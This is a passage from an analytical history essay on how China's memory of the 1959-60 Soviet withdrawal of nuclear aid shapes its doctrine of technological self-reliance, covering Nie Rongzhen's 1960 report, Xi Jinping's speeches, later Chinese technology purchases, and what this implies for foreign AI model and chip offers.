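The June 1959 letter forced the leadership to plan for a bomb without the Soviet design. In July, during a party conference at Lushan, Zhou Enlai told Song Renqiong, the minister for the nuclear industry, and his colleague Liu Jie that the Central Committee had decided "to use our own hands and start from the very beginning", and to allow eight years for the bomb. Song published this quotation in a 1990 reminiscence, so it may be more polished than what Zhou said. The eight-year schedule is more certain because the ministry based its targets on it. The ministry aimed to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have bombs in stock in eight, which meant 1967.

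China already had a working reactor, thousands of newly trained staff and an enrichment plant under construction, and Soviet specialists were still working in its nuclear industry. But the new timetable looks like an admission that the work would go more slowly. In 1957 the ministry had planned to have a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962. Zhou now told it to cut back some projects and concentrate on the most urgent problems, and he called on every other branch of the economy to help. China later code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

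On 11 November 1959, a few weeks after Khrushchev's quarrel with the Chinese leaders in October, Nie sent the party leadership a report on materials for new technology. Shen and Xia quote him as writing that China should "rely primarily on our own efforts" and try to win foreign aid "secondarily". Mao had set this order of priority the year before, and in substance in 1945. Nie was turning it into an instruction for one branch of industry, not stating a national philosophy, at a time when Moscow was becoming less willing to provide aid.

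### Nie's report of 3 July 1960

Nie set out the policy at greater length the following summer, in a report to Mao and the Central Committee. He was responding to a year of delays and refusals, and finished the report about two weeks before the Soviet Embassy in Beijing announced the general recall. Moscow had already called home its experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy, but Nie still expected to have Soviet specialists in China and gave instructions for managing them. The party's history journal published an abridged version of the report in 1996, and the omitted passages might change the emphasis.

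Nie (1960), in *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)*, began with the Soviet hold on key technology. Even where the two countries had signed agreements, he wrote, Moscow first delayed, then put the Chinese off, and finally ignored them. He said it had cut off defence technology and was restricting new civilian technology as far as it could. The English translation uses the word "stranglehold", but the Chinese verb, *qia*, can mean blocking a passage as well as gripping a throat. Nie expected no more help until the two parties settled their political differences. He evidently thought Moscow was withholding technology because of the political quarrel, though he did not report any Soviet official saying China could have the technology if it gave way.

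Nie wrote that the situation was "really infuriating", but that anger was useless and the pressure might drive Chinese science forward. He reminded Mao of He Yingqin, the Nationalist general who had withheld 300,000 yuan of military funds in the hope of starving the communists, and had instead provoked the Yan'an production drive. Nie conceded that the two cases were not entirely comparable, but he did not mention one large difference. Most of the soldiers at Yan'an came from farming families and knew how to grow millet, whereas nobody in China had ever built an enrichment plant.

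Nie also criticized the habit of dependence. During the first five-year plan, from 1953 to 1957, the Soviet Union had designed almost all of China's important construction projects, and China had imported most of the equipment in complete sets. Nie thought this had been very helpful because it let the Chinese master the technology quickly, but that it had also left some of them with a habit of "blindly holding out our hands". This complaint differs from the one about Moscow's hold, since even an entirely reliable supplier can encourage the habit. Nie blamed Chinese attitudes, as Mao had in 1958.

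Nie also argued that China was now capable of self-reliance. He said it could solve most ordinary industrial problems itself and had built a foundation in advanced technology from nothing. He credited this to the two years since 1958, when Mao had urged scientists to "liberate our minds". Those years were also the Great Leap Forward, Mao's crash campaign to raise output, which by July 1960 had helped bring on a catastrophic famine. Nie did not mention the famine, and his confidence should be treated with some caution. Soviet training and equipment had also done much to lay the technological foundation. Still, Nie thought he had to show that self-reliance was feasible, and his case for it rested on China already having some ability of its own.

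Nie's stated aim was to "keep total initiative" and avoid falling under the control of others, in economic development as well as defence. He admitted that this would cost more money and sometimes take longer, but said China would train people with real ability in return. As a goal, he proposed launching a satellite. The Soviet Union had launched its first one forty years after its revolution, and he said China could do it in half the time if it worked quietly for ten years. China launched its first satellite in April 1970, two months before the ten years were up.

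Nie wrote that Chinese officials should ask for help promised in an agreement when it fell due. If Moscow refused, they should not press, but simply "keep account" of what it had failed to deliver. The Chinese staff in Moscow had asked repeatedly for months, and the rebuffs had made China look desperate, which only made the Soviet side "more cocky and more controlling". Nie wanted his staff to hide China's need because a supplier has more leverage over a customer who is visibly in need. They were to make no new requests beyond the existing agreements. China would still carry out its own promises exactly, including sending technical data to the Soviet Union and receiving its study teams.

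Nie wanted the Chinese to learn what they could from the Soviet specialists already in the country and treat them well, but saw no need to try to keep the average ones when their terms ended. Moscow would not send new experts in the important fields, and some of those who did come were only "observers". He also wanted China to send fewer students to the Soviet Union, although this contact was still available. The students were learning little that was new, and he feared that young people would pick up "revisionist" ideas, as the Chinese called Khrushchev's departures from communist doctrine.

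In the final part of the report, Nie wrote that self-reliance did not at all mean China would isolate itself. China had to study and master all the world's advanced science, he argued, and to be self-reliant it needed *more* foreign information. It could get less and less from the Soviet Union, so he proposed a vigorous effort to gather scientific and technical intelligence from the capitalist countries. The Chinese word for intelligence, *qingbao*, covers collecting published research as well as spying, and Nie's phrase "through various means" allows for both.

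### Zhou's notes and Mao's debt

Zhou commented on the report on 11 July. He agreed with most of it but was more flexible about new requests. He wrote that China should make few requests but not stop altogether, because stopping might have the opposite effect. Officials could propose an extension for a specialist who was both good and absolutely necessary. If Moscow wanted to withdraw specialists early, officials should try once to keep them. If Moscow withdrew them without asking, officials should express regret. Within days, Moscow announced that it was withdrawing them.

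Zhou (1960) opens with a call for independence, self-reliance and *lizu guonei*, which means keeping one's footing at home. The published English version, in *Some Remarks by Zhou Enlai on a Report by Nie Rongzhen*, mistranslates the last phrase as "autarky", which means doing without foreign trade. A few lines later, Zhou told officials to buy essential technical material from Western countries and to get what they could not buy "through other means". His four instructions were to ask, study, buy and do intensive research. The last mattered most, because without research of its own, he wrote, China would invent nothing and would also be unable to use or develop what it had asked for, studied and bought.

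On 18 July, at the leadership's meeting in the seaside resort of Beidaihe, Mao said that China must resolve to work on advanced technology (Mao 1960, *Mao Zedong's Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference (Excerpt)*). His response to Khrushchev's refusal to supply it is "Fine!" in the English version, though the Chinese is closer to "excellent". He said the debt would have been hard to repay if Khrushchev had supplied it. Nie had used the same word for debt, *zhang*, two weeks earlier to describe the account China would keep of undelivered Soviet promises.

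Mao is unlikely to have been glad, since he had wanted Khrushchev's nuclear help since 1954 and Nie had just called the Soviet refusals infuriating. He probably made the remark in large part to keep up morale. But it also reflected an older concern, as he had objected to the conditions on Soviet aid in the submarine and radio station quarrels of 1958. He did not explain at Beidaihe whether China would have owed money or obedience, but given those quarrels, he was probably thinking of more than money.

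He also reminded his colleagues that the Soviet people had helped China for ten years and that "we cannot forget this". He held up the Soviet Union as the model to follow, saying it had built socialism by relying on itself from 1917 to 1945. But the Soviet Union had not relied only on itself. Soviet planners bought Western machinery and hired Western engineers in large numbers around 1930, and the United States sent vast quantities of supplies during the Second World War. The Soviet record is closer to what Nie and Zhou were recommending.

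### What the doctrine implies for a later offer

The leaders claimed that depending on a foreign supplier is risky, that aid creates an obligation, and that China should keep learning from abroad. A person could hold any one of these views without the others, and they have different implications for how to respond when a foreign government or company offers technology.

Nie's fear of falling under others' control is a reason to consider what a supplier could later take away. It counts heavily against revocable access, such as an AI model on its owner's servers, and much less against a copy of the model weights. His worry about the habit of dependence applies to both, because a ministry with a good foreign model has less reason to pay for a worse Chinese one, even if nobody can ever switch the foreign model off. Yet Nie thought that importing whole Soviet factories had done China a lot of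 good, so he can hardly have believed that the habit was reason enough to refuse foreign technology.

Mao's point about debt is a reason to consider what China would give in return for AI access. A buyer who pays in cash owes nothing afterwards. Someone worried mainly about debt would rather rent foreign chips at the market rate than accept free model weights in return for political commitments. Someone worried mainly about control would prefer the weights, as long as the commitments did not give the supplier a say in Chinese policy. Weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download ease both worries, because the developer cannot take them back and China owes nobody a favour.

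The third claim favours accepting an offer, especially one that would teach Chinese engineers something. Model weights would teach them more than answers from a distant server. Learning from a supplier does not require trusting it. In July 1960 Zhou wanted his officials to learn all they could from Soviet specialists, even though he thought Moscow might withdraw them. He would not have accepted a foreign supply that replaced China's own research, because he thought China could not make proper use of the supply without that research.

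## The view that foreign access is a means of control

In July 1960 Zhou Enlai still expected to buy much of what China needed from the West. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in November 2012, has been more pessimistic. On 4 March 2013 he told a meeting of scientists and science officials that when China was weak everyone had wanted to sell it technology, but that nobody wanted to now, for fear of making it strong. He said money could not buy core technology, especially in defence (花钱买不来). Officials later reprinted the remarks in *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (Xi 2023), a collection of his statements on science for a party study campaign.

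Xi was complaining about China being denied access, but people who see foreign access as a means of control also worry about suppliers who do sell, because once China relies on a product, the seller can threaten to stop supplying it.

### Why a sincere offer can still be dangerous

The strongest argument for this view holds even if the supplier is honest. Khrushchev may well have meant to deliver the teaching model when he promised it in October 1957, because he needed Mao's support. By June 1959 he wanted a test ban, and a Chinese bomb stood in the way. Someone who takes this history seriously could believe that an American company means its offer of model access and still doubt that the company, or the government that regulates it, will want the same thing in two years.

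A ministry comes to rely more on a foreign model as it trains staff to use it and builds software around it. In September 2013 Xi described a vicious circle of importing, falling behind and importing again (引进——落后——再引进), which he blamed on a habit of buying technology without absorbing it. In March that year he had warned that new Chinese technology could not improve if nobody used it. By this reasoning, a good foreign product does harm by taking away customers whose money and complaints would have improved the domestic one.

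Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, made a similar point about chips in 2023. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, he argued that China urgently needed a closed domestic supply chain, in which Chinese firms buy from and sell to one another, and that American controls would make it easier for them to choose this. He wanted to end the "passive situation" in which leading Chinese firms "are repeatedly embargoed", as translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. If he is right, a generous offer of foreign chips would set the project back by giving those firms less reason to buy Chinese ones. But Lu also thought that China could use its huge market, which gives it purchasing power it lacked in 1960, as leverage over the scope of the controls.

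The argument also depends on when a supplier is likely to cut off access. Suppose that a country faces a serious crisis in one year out of twenty, and its foreign supplier cuts it off equally often. If the two events are unrelated, they fall in the same year once in 400 years on average. If the supplier cuts access because of the crisis, they coincide once in twenty years. The supplier is equally reliable on average in both cases, but in the second the customer is twenty times more likely to lose access when it matters most. A war over Taiwan, for example, would give Washington its strongest reason to cut off Chinese users just when Beijing most needed any AI it relied on.

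The Soviet record supports this last step only in part. In September 1958, while Chinese guns were shelling Jinmen, Moscow signed the supplementary agreement on nuclear projects, so a military crisis did not immediately stop the aid. Moscow cut it later, first over the test ban and then during a quarrel about doctrine. China was not at war then, although the timing was still bad because Soviet engineers had to leave the Lanzhou enrichment plant before they finished installing equipment.

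Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to an AI model on a foreign server, because the owner of the satellites can degrade the signal or switch it off. Jiao and Sun (2025), in *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, trace China's own system, BeiDou, to three confrontations in the 1990s that they connect with the country's weakness in navigation: the *Yinhe* affair, in which the United States pursued a Chinese cargo ship; the Taiwan Strait crisis; and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Jiao and Sun, historians of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also write that the Soviet leadership under Khrushchev tried to use nuclear weapons to threaten and control China's sovereignty (威胁、控制中国的独立主权).

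### How the Soviet withdrawal became a public story

The Chinese government disclosed on 15 August 1963 that the Soviet Union had broken a promise to provide a sample atomic bomb. Ten days earlier, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and Beijing wanted to show that Moscow was helping Washington keep China from getting the bomb. In December the *People's Daily* added figures for withdrawn experts and cancelled contracts. These statements established the lasting account, in which the Soviet Union broke its agreement and withdrew its experts, and China continued alone.

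Foreign scholars soon repeated the outline of the Chinese account. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (1969), published in *The China Quarterly*, ranks the Soviet refusal of nuclear help among the most important causes of the split. It attributes the story of the broken promise to the Chinese side, then adds that China "went ahead on its own". The Chinese account was part of a polemic and exaggerated how completely Moscow had abandoned the 1957 accord, but its central grievance was real. The story also ended in success for China, which tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964.

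The bomb's code name, 596, was a more private reminder of the Soviet letter of June 1959 for the people building it. Chinese writers also call it the *zhengqi* bomb (争气弹), from a word for proving oneself to people who expect one to fail. Nie had used the word in July 1960, when he wrote that China had to *zhengqi* and rely on itself. Khrushchev fell from power two days before the test. Jiao and Sun quote Mao marking the two events by adapting a line of classical verse to say that one flower had fallen and another had bloomed, and that nobody could do anything about either.

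The bomb later became part of a larger story called Two Bombs, One Satellite (两弹一星). According to *冷战时代的中国如何造出“两弹一星”* (Yu and Zheng, 2015), the phrase first referred to the atomic bomb, the missile and the satellite. The Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles. People later extended the first *dan* to include the hydrogen bomb.

In September 1999 President Jiang Zemin awarded medals to 23 scientists and engineers for this work. He defined the "spirit" of the programmes as love of country, selfless dedication, self-reliance, hard work, cooperation and the courage to climb. His term for self-reliance, *zili gengsheng*, was the one used at Yan'an. Jiang's list describes how Chinese scientists should behave but doesn't explain why the Soviet engineers went home.

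Party education has mostly kept to this moral lesson. 科学家精神丛书编写组 (2023), which edits an official series on the "scientists' spirit", calls Two Bombs, One Satellite a spiritual monument (精神丰碑) and links it to patriotism, dedication and good research conduct. *理论学习参考* (2021), a study periodical, marked the party's centenary with an issue that included Xi's speech to the national academies and an article on history as a source of strength for technological self-reliance.

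### What Xi and the official media say now

Xi has invoked the bomb programme both to praise China's political system and to argue against dependence on foreign technology. In March 2013 he credited the programme to the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks (集中力量办大事), a claim that would hold even if Moscow had kept its promises. That December, in a written comment on computer operating systems, he said China had to end its subjection to others in some key technologies and called for the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite. Edward Snowden had exposed American surveillance through technology companies six months earlier, which gave Xi a fresh reason to worry about foreign software.

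Xi returned to the theme in April 2018, days after Washington announced that it would cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from American components. According to New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018), while visiting a memory chip maker in Wuhan, he recalled how the Chinese had "tightened their belts" to build Two Bombs, One Satellite under foreign blockade. He said China should now "cast aside illusions" and rely on itself.

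On 28 May 2018 Xi told the national academies, in his best-known formula, that China cannot get key core technologies by asking, buying or begging (要不来、买不来、讨不来). The milder English text, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), keeps the point about buying but replaces asking and begging with a warning that such technologies "may not be available when needed" or on demand. Xi added that China could guarantee its economic and military security only by holding these technologies in its own hands. *"鼎新"带动"革故" 创新决胜未来* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2018), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him using the old term *zili gengsheng* for the foundation of China's place among nations.

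Official texts now more often use *zili ziqiang* (自立自强), which means standing on one's own feet and becoming strong. English translations tend to use "self-reliance" for both this term and the older one, which obscures the change in wording. The newer term puts more emphasis on becoming a leader and less on enduring hardship.

AI has become central to these appeals. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, and urged work on advanced chips and basic software. In February 2026, on his first inspection of the 2026–2030 plan period, he visited a Beijing park for domestic information technology and called technological self-reliance the key to building a strong modern country, according to Huanqiu's *开局之年首次考察,习近平总书记关注科技自立自强* (2026). The commentary notes that the new plan's guidelines call for "high-level" (高水平) self-reliance,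 a stronger demand than in the previous plan.

On 6 March 2026 Xi repeated the 2018 formula to political advisers. Yuan (2026), in *习近平强调,解决“要不来、买不来、讨不来”的问题*, quotes him as saying China now had to deal more with strategic shortages, the things it could not get by asking, buying or begging. He also said that science could not cover everything and that China had to choose what to work on, which falls short of a plan to make everything at home.

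In a speech on 8 July, Xi told the country's leading scientists that the plan period would be critical for building China's scientific strength. He called for faster progress towards high-level self-reliance (高水平科技自立自强) and a leading position in science and technology by 2035, according to the Xinhua report in China Information News (2026). In the speech, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), he put AI first in his list of recent Chinese advances and named data, computing power and algorithms as its key ingredients. Computing power is the easiest of these for a foreign government to withhold, because it depends on machines that somebody has to ship or rent out.

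Nine days later, at an AI conference in Shanghai, Xi sounded more like an advocate of foreign access. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he praised open source and sharing, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The headline of South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026) makes it fairly clear that he meant the United States. This position is compatible with his July speech to the scientists, since Nie too had wanted China to rely on itself and learn from everyone. A government that fears its suppliers will want both to depend on them less and to limit their power to refuse.

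Chinese officials have their own answer in open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026) opens with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and calls it the largest open-source model so far by parameter count, the count of numbers that make up the model. It presents Kimi K3 and models from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, as results of self-reliance.

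### The chokehold phrase

Chinese officials and journalists describe technological dependence as *ka bozi* (卡脖子), or gripping someone by the neck. Xi used the phrase on 21 August 2013, when he told the science ministry to make a great effort in key fields and wherever others had China by the neck. This was more than four years before the ZTE case, so the fear predates the American measures now usually cited to illustrate it.

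English translations of *ka bozi*, literally "gripping the neck", often drop the image of the neck. The translators of Xi's May 2018 speech wrote "bottleneck sectors", while *Xi calls for breakthrough in technology* (Hu, 2018), in the state-run China Daily, used "fields subject to other countries' control". People's Daily Online's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026) uses "chokepoint". Unlike a bottleneck, which can arise without anyone causing it, a grip on the neck implies someone who can tighten or release it. *Ka bozi* therefore suggests leverage more strongly than Xi's formula about begging and buying does.

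The wording is close to Nie's in 1960, when he wrote that Moscow was "gripping us" (卡住我们) on key technology and that its aid had become tight everywhere (处处卡紧). His verb, 卡, is the first character of *ka bozi*, though he did not mention a neck (*bozi*). Dictionaries give the reading of 卡 as *qia* in both phrases, but many people say *ka*.

Nie said China had to avoid being under another's control, *shouzhi yuren* (受制于人), and Xi used exactly the same phrase several times in 2013. This is weak evidence that Xi borrowed from Nie, because the expression is very old. In the third-century *Records of the Three Kingdoms*, the ruler Sun Quan uses it when he refuses to put his land and army under another man's control. The verb *ka* is also common, and in July 2026 Xi used it for blockages (卡点堵点) in China's own research system. Nie and Xi may simply have used ordinary Chinese to describe a similar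 problem.

### Where 1960 and AI appear together

Jiao and Sun come close to explicitly connecting the Soviet withdrawal with AI access. They describe the June 1959 letter and the recall of Soviet experts, and they list AI, quantum information and microelectronics among the fields that matter to national power today as the bomb did then. One of their headings contrasts independence with vassalage (独立与附庸). But they conclude that China should master such technologies itself, and they do not discuss what it should do if a foreign company offers it a model or chips.

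It is unknown how often Chinese writers apply the Soviet recall to foreign AI offers. Official texts often refer more loosely to blockade. Xinmin Weekly (2024), a Shanghai magazine, credits self-reliance for Two Bombs, One Satellite and says that China's defence technology has developed under deliberate containment and blockade by "some countries" since 1949. It lists AI among the results, alongside aircraft carriers and quantum communication. In New America's account of the 2018 visit to Wuhan, Xi also spoke of foreign blockade, but the account does not mention the Soviet withdrawal. The Global Times article on Kimi K3 does not mention 1960 either.

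The vagueness may be deliberate. "Blockade" covers both the Western embargo and the Soviet withdrawal. It also avoids offending Moscow, now a close partner, and leaves out the substantial help that the Soviet Union gave for several years. An appeal to self-reliance, or even to Two Bombs, One Satellite, is not by itself evidence that the speaker is thinking of the Soviet withdrawal, because the American embargo of the 1950s or the ZTE case would support the same appeal.

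### What the commemoration leaves out

One objection to the official story is that its lessons are selective. Jiao and Sun themselves report that Moscow sent nearly a thousand experts and helped with uranium mines, a fuel-rod plant, the nuclear test site and the first reactor. They quote Nie's recollection that the Soviet side did provide many key technologies (关键技术) for making nuclear weapons. Yet they later write that China received no core technology (核心技术) from abroad and met with obstruction. Both statements can be true only if "core" has a narrow meaning, such as the sample bomb and its blueprints. Even then, Soviet designers had explained to Chinese scientists in 1958 how a bomb works.

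Their choice of quotations is slanted the same way. They repeat Mao's remark of July 1960 that a debt to Khrushchev would have been hard to repay, but omit the line just before it in the published excerpt, where Mao said China could not forget Soviet help. They also begin their list of triumphs with a missile of China's own design, launched in June 1964. Yu and Zheng begin theirs on 5 November 1960, when China successfully launched a short-range missile copied (仿制) from the Soviet R-2, about ten weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left.

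Official history treats the cost of the bomb in a similar way. Before the first test, Louis Cha, a novelist and newspaper owner in Hong Kong, argued that China should spend the money on its people's livelihood. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, replied that the Chinese could do without trousers but not without the bomb. Jiao and Sun think the successful test settled the matter in Chen's favour. The test showed that China could build a bomb, but Cha's argument was about priorities and didn't assume that China would fail.

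Chinese scholarship is less uniform than the commemoration. In the same journal issue as Jiao and Sun's article, Cui and Wang (2025) state plainly in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs* that Moscow extended its aid to the bomb itself in 1957 and later restricted it. The title of Shen (2003), *蘇聯對中國研製核武器的幫助與制約*, includes both "help" and "restriction". Shen drew on Russian documents and oral histories that, he wrote, many Chinese researchers had never seen or cited. A lack of sources, as well as politics, may therefore explain some of the earlier silence about Soviet help.

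These omissions badly weaken the claim that China built the bomb alone. They weaken the argument about control much less, and the omitted facts strengthen part of it, because the more China relied on Soviet engineers, the more Moscow could hurt it by recalling them. But the same facts count against Xi's formula about asking, buying and begging. China asked Moscow for nuclear technology in the 1950s and received a reactor, missiles and equipment for an enrichment plant. An official who knew the whole history could fear a supplier's power to cut off aid and still think that China had been right to ask.

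## The view that China takes foreign technology when it is useful

Soviet engineers left Lanzhou in 1960. In July 2001, a new plant there began enriching uranium with centrifuges that China had bought from Russia. Purchases like this are the main evidence for the view that the Soviet withdrawal did not determine China's later policy. On this view, Chinese leaders remembered the withdrawal but still bought good foreign technology when someone would sell it, while trying to make sure that no supplier could hurt them as badly again.

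China soon resumed buying foreign machinery. Between 1955 and 1960 it bought almost all its imported machinery from the Soviet Union, according to *Chinas Maschinenbauindustrie* (1973), a German survey of the Chinese machine industry. Machinery imports fell from $980 million in 1959 to $120 million in 1962, partly because the famine had left China short of money. By 1966 they had risen to $455 million, although the United States still refused to trade with China.

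### Whole plants from the West, 1973

In 1973, the State Planning Commission proposed spending $4.3 billion on complete Western factories over three to five years. This began China's largest purchase of foreign technology between the Soviet recall and Mao's death. Xinmin Weekly describes it as China's second great wave of technology imports, after the 156 Soviet industrial projects of the 1950s. The plan covered fertiliser, synthetic fibres, petrochemicals, metallurgy, power and precision machinery. The magazine lists suppliers in Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain.

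Mao had already told President Nixon in February 1972 that he had changed his mind about trade. He said China had stubbornly refused small deals and exchanges of people for more than ten years because the big disputes remained unsolved, and that this "included me". He later found that the Americans were right, he said. Xinmin Evening News' *风云际会的1971* (2012), which quotes the conversation, connects the thaw with a shortage of food and clothing in China. Fertiliser and fibre plants directly addressed that shortage.

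China learned to run these factories, but it had bought them whole, a habit Nie Rongzhen had criticised in 1960. China limited its exposure mainly by spreading the orders over several countries. A fertiliser plant also keeps working after the seller's engineers leave, as long as the owner can get spare parts.

China's leaders kept talking about self-reliance while they bought foreign technology. In January 1975 Zhou Enlai told the national legislature that over the previous ten years China had completed 1,100 large and medium projects by relying on its own strength (依靠自己的力量). He also boasted that China had no foreign debt. Yet by August 1974 China had signed contracts for 56 complete foreign plants and owed about $2 billion for them, so he was presumably not counting deferred payments to suppliers. Speeches about self-reliance are therefore a poor guide to what a Chinese government is buying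 at the time.

### Market access in exchange for technology

From 1978, Deng Xiaoping's reforms gave China another way to acquire technology from abroad. Foreign companies could sell to Chinese customers if they manufactured in China and shared some of their methods, a policy the Chinese came to call "trading the market for technology".

Volkswagen was an early case. In 1984 it signed an agreement for China's first joint venture to make passenger cars, and the Shanghai factory began producing the Santana saloon in 1985. The cars were at first assembled from imported kits, but according to Xinmin Weekly, Volkswagen set a strict timetable for switching to Chinese-made parts, which forced local suppliers to improve. China acquired a parts industry and became less dependent on imported kits, though the car was still a Volkswagen design. Sharing ownership of the factory with a foreign company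 was easier for China's leaders to accept than the jointly owned naval radio station that Mao had refused Moscow in 1958, because the factory had no military role.

In later years, Beijing increasingly made technology transfer a condition of winning contracts or doing business in China, according to Feigenbaum (2017) in *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism*. The stated aim was to absorb imported technology and then improve on it.

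### Fighters from Moscow

After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the United States and western Europe stopped selling arms to China, and China turned to Moscow for them. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, counts 26 Su-27 fighters delivered in 1992 and 24 in 1996. The Federation of American Scientists counts 48 and puts their price at $1.7 billion.

China then bought the right to build the aircraft itself. Aviation Week's *Shenyang J-11/J-15/J-16* dates the sale of a 15-year licence to 1995, while FAS dates the agreement to February 1996. Published prices range from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The licence allowed the Shenyang aircraft company to build up to 200 fighters under the name J-11, but not to export them. Shenyang assembled the first two from Russian kits in December 1998.

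According to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, Russia had protected itself by keeping engine and avionics production at home. In 2004, after assembling about 100 Su-27s, China cancelled the rest of the order, saying that the aircraft no longer met its needs. Three years later it revealed its own version, the J-11B. Russia officially declared it a copy in April 2008 and threatened legal action.

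The licence and the copying did not end China's dependence on foreign arms. *China's Energy and Security Relations with Russia* (2011), published by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, estimates that Russia supplied more than 90 per cent of China's imports of major weapons between 1991 and 2010. Ukraine also sold China engines, an unfinished aircraft carrier and, in 2009, four landing craft for about $350 million. But China could not diversify its suppliers very far, and engines remained a weakness of its arms industry.

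Russia's need for the money protected China more. Siemon Wezeman, also of SIPRI, writes that China took between 34 and 60 per cent of Russia's exports of major weapons each year from 1999 to 2006, and that exports kept the Russian arms industry in business. Cutting China off would have deprived Russia's own factories of income they needed. Khrushchev faced no such loss in 1959, because Moscow did not depend on its sales to China.

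China kept buying Russian fighters after it had learned to build similar aircraft. In 2015 it ordered 24 Su-35s, a more advanced model. Kashin (2016), in *Why Is China Buying Russian Fighter Jets?*, puts the price at $2 billion. He thinks it very unlikely that China meant to copy the aircraft, because it could not have reverse engineered the engines and radar in any reasonable time. He argues that the air force wanted to compare its own J-11 with the Su-35 and see how Russian designers had solved the same problems. Nationalists in the Chinese government opposed buying foreign arms but lost the argument.

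### Reactors and centrifuges

China spread its nuclear orders much more widely. According to *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015), China decided in 1995 to build eight power reactors, with two to be Chinese and two each to be supplied by France, Canada and Russia. If any one of these governments had withdrawn, six of the eight reactors would have been unaffected.

The two Russian reactors went to Tianwan, on the coast north of Shanghai, under a contract signed at the end of 1997. The environmental group Bellona (1998) reported that Russia would provide equipment and training, and that the price might change if Chinese industry could supply some of the equipment. China's share of the work grew with each order. For the next two reactors, ordered in November 2010, the Chinese owner designed and supplied the non-nuclear part of the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Contractual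 details finalised for Tianwan phase II* (2011). Units 5 and 6 there are Chinese designs.

A reactor's owner has to replace part of its fuel every year or two, which gives the fuel supplier some power to shut the reactor down. China dealt with this by buying the technology to make the fuel itself. Russia provided the first load and three reloads for the first two Tianwan reactors, and in 2009 a factory at Yibin, in Sichuan, began making Russian-type fuel with transferred technology. A 2010 contract worth about $500 million covered six more reloads and the technology for a newer type of fuel, according to the World Nuclear Association's *China's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The factory still uses Russian components, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, so Moscow could still disrupt the fuel supply, though more slowly than by withholding finished fuel.

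Enrichment is the closest comparison with the 1950s, because it was the step where China had most needed Soviet help. China wanted to replace the diffusion machines at Lanzhou with centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning the gas and use far less electricity. Chinese scientists had worked on centrifuges since 1958. Zhang writes that a pilot plant built in the mid-1980s did not work well, and that China decided in the early 1990s to import Russian machines.

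Under agreements in 1993, 1996 and 2008, Russia supplied centrifuges with a combined capacity of 1.5 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year. Chinese staff built and ran the plants, and Chinese engineers designed their own centrifuges, probably based on the Russian technology. They made their first in 2002 and opened a demonstration plant at Lanzhou in 2010. Zhang estimates that by 2015 China had about 4.5 million units of civilian capacity, only a third of it supplied by Russia. The state nuclear company announced in June 2013 that it was completely independent in enrichment technology, and in March 2018 it announced an improved generation of centrifuges (China Daily, *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges*, 2018).

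China kept buying from Russia even after it could do without Russian help. It signed the last centrifuge agreement in May 2008, almost a year after work started on the Chinese demonstration plant. In 2018 it agreed to buy four more Russian reactors, along with help on an experimental fast reactor, according to Enerdata's *China will build four new VVER-1200 units at Tianwan and Xudabao*.

### Alternating policies or a constant aim

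China relied on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, bought little foreign technology in the early 1960s, opened up from the 1970s, and grew warier again under Xi Jinping. This history suggests that its policy swings between openness and self-reliance. If so, China's response to a foreign offer depends a good deal on when the offer is made.

But China could buy only what others were willing to sell. Dai (2010), in *美国“贸易自由化”政策与中国“改革开放”(1969～1975)*, attributes China's imports in the 1970s partly to American policy. The Nixon administration lifted its own controls on trade with China and relaxed those the Western allies operated jointly, and China began importing advanced equipment on a large scale. Dai, a Cold War historian in Shanghai, argues that these imports also laid the foundations for Deng's reforms. Western trade controls therefore explain some of the Chinese self-reliance in the 1960s that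 looks like a preference.

Feigenbaum, a former American diplomat who has written a history of China's weapons scientists, sees more continuity than the idea of swings suggests. He writes that the Soviet cut-off convinced Mao and his colleagues that they had to end their dependence on foreigners for good. Nie and the other leaders of the weapons programmes came to treat advanced technology as a source of national power, and Feigenbaum traces this outlook through five top leaders. In 1986 this outlook spread to civilian research through the 863 Plan, a state programme covering seven fields of high technology. Civilian scientists and officials led five of its planning groups, and the weapons agency led two.

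Feigenbaum argues that China has used purchases, joint ventures, reverse engineering and theft to build its own capability. He gives the example of airliners, which China buys from Boeing and Airbus while its own manufacturers try to compete with them. If he is right, an offer of technology would appeal to Beijing if it helped Chinese engineers build their own version, whatever the political mood. The fighters and centrifuges fit this view better than the idea of swings, because China bought them while running domestic programmes. The fertiliser plants of 1973 fit less well, because China needed the fertiliser whether or not anyone learned to build the plants.

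Gewirtz (2020), a historian of China's reforms, writes that Chinese leaders have long seen economic ties with the United States as a source of growth, risk and leverage over others. From Deng onwards they pursued growth while limiting the risk, and most officials thought this approach worthwhile. Xi gave more weight to the risk, although Gewirtz thinks he still wanted to keep access to foreign technology for as long as possible. Both scholars' accounts are compatible with the memory of 1960 having some influence. It could make Chinese officials insist on a domestic alternative without making them refuse to buy foreign technology.

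### Friendly sellers, weak sellers and rivals

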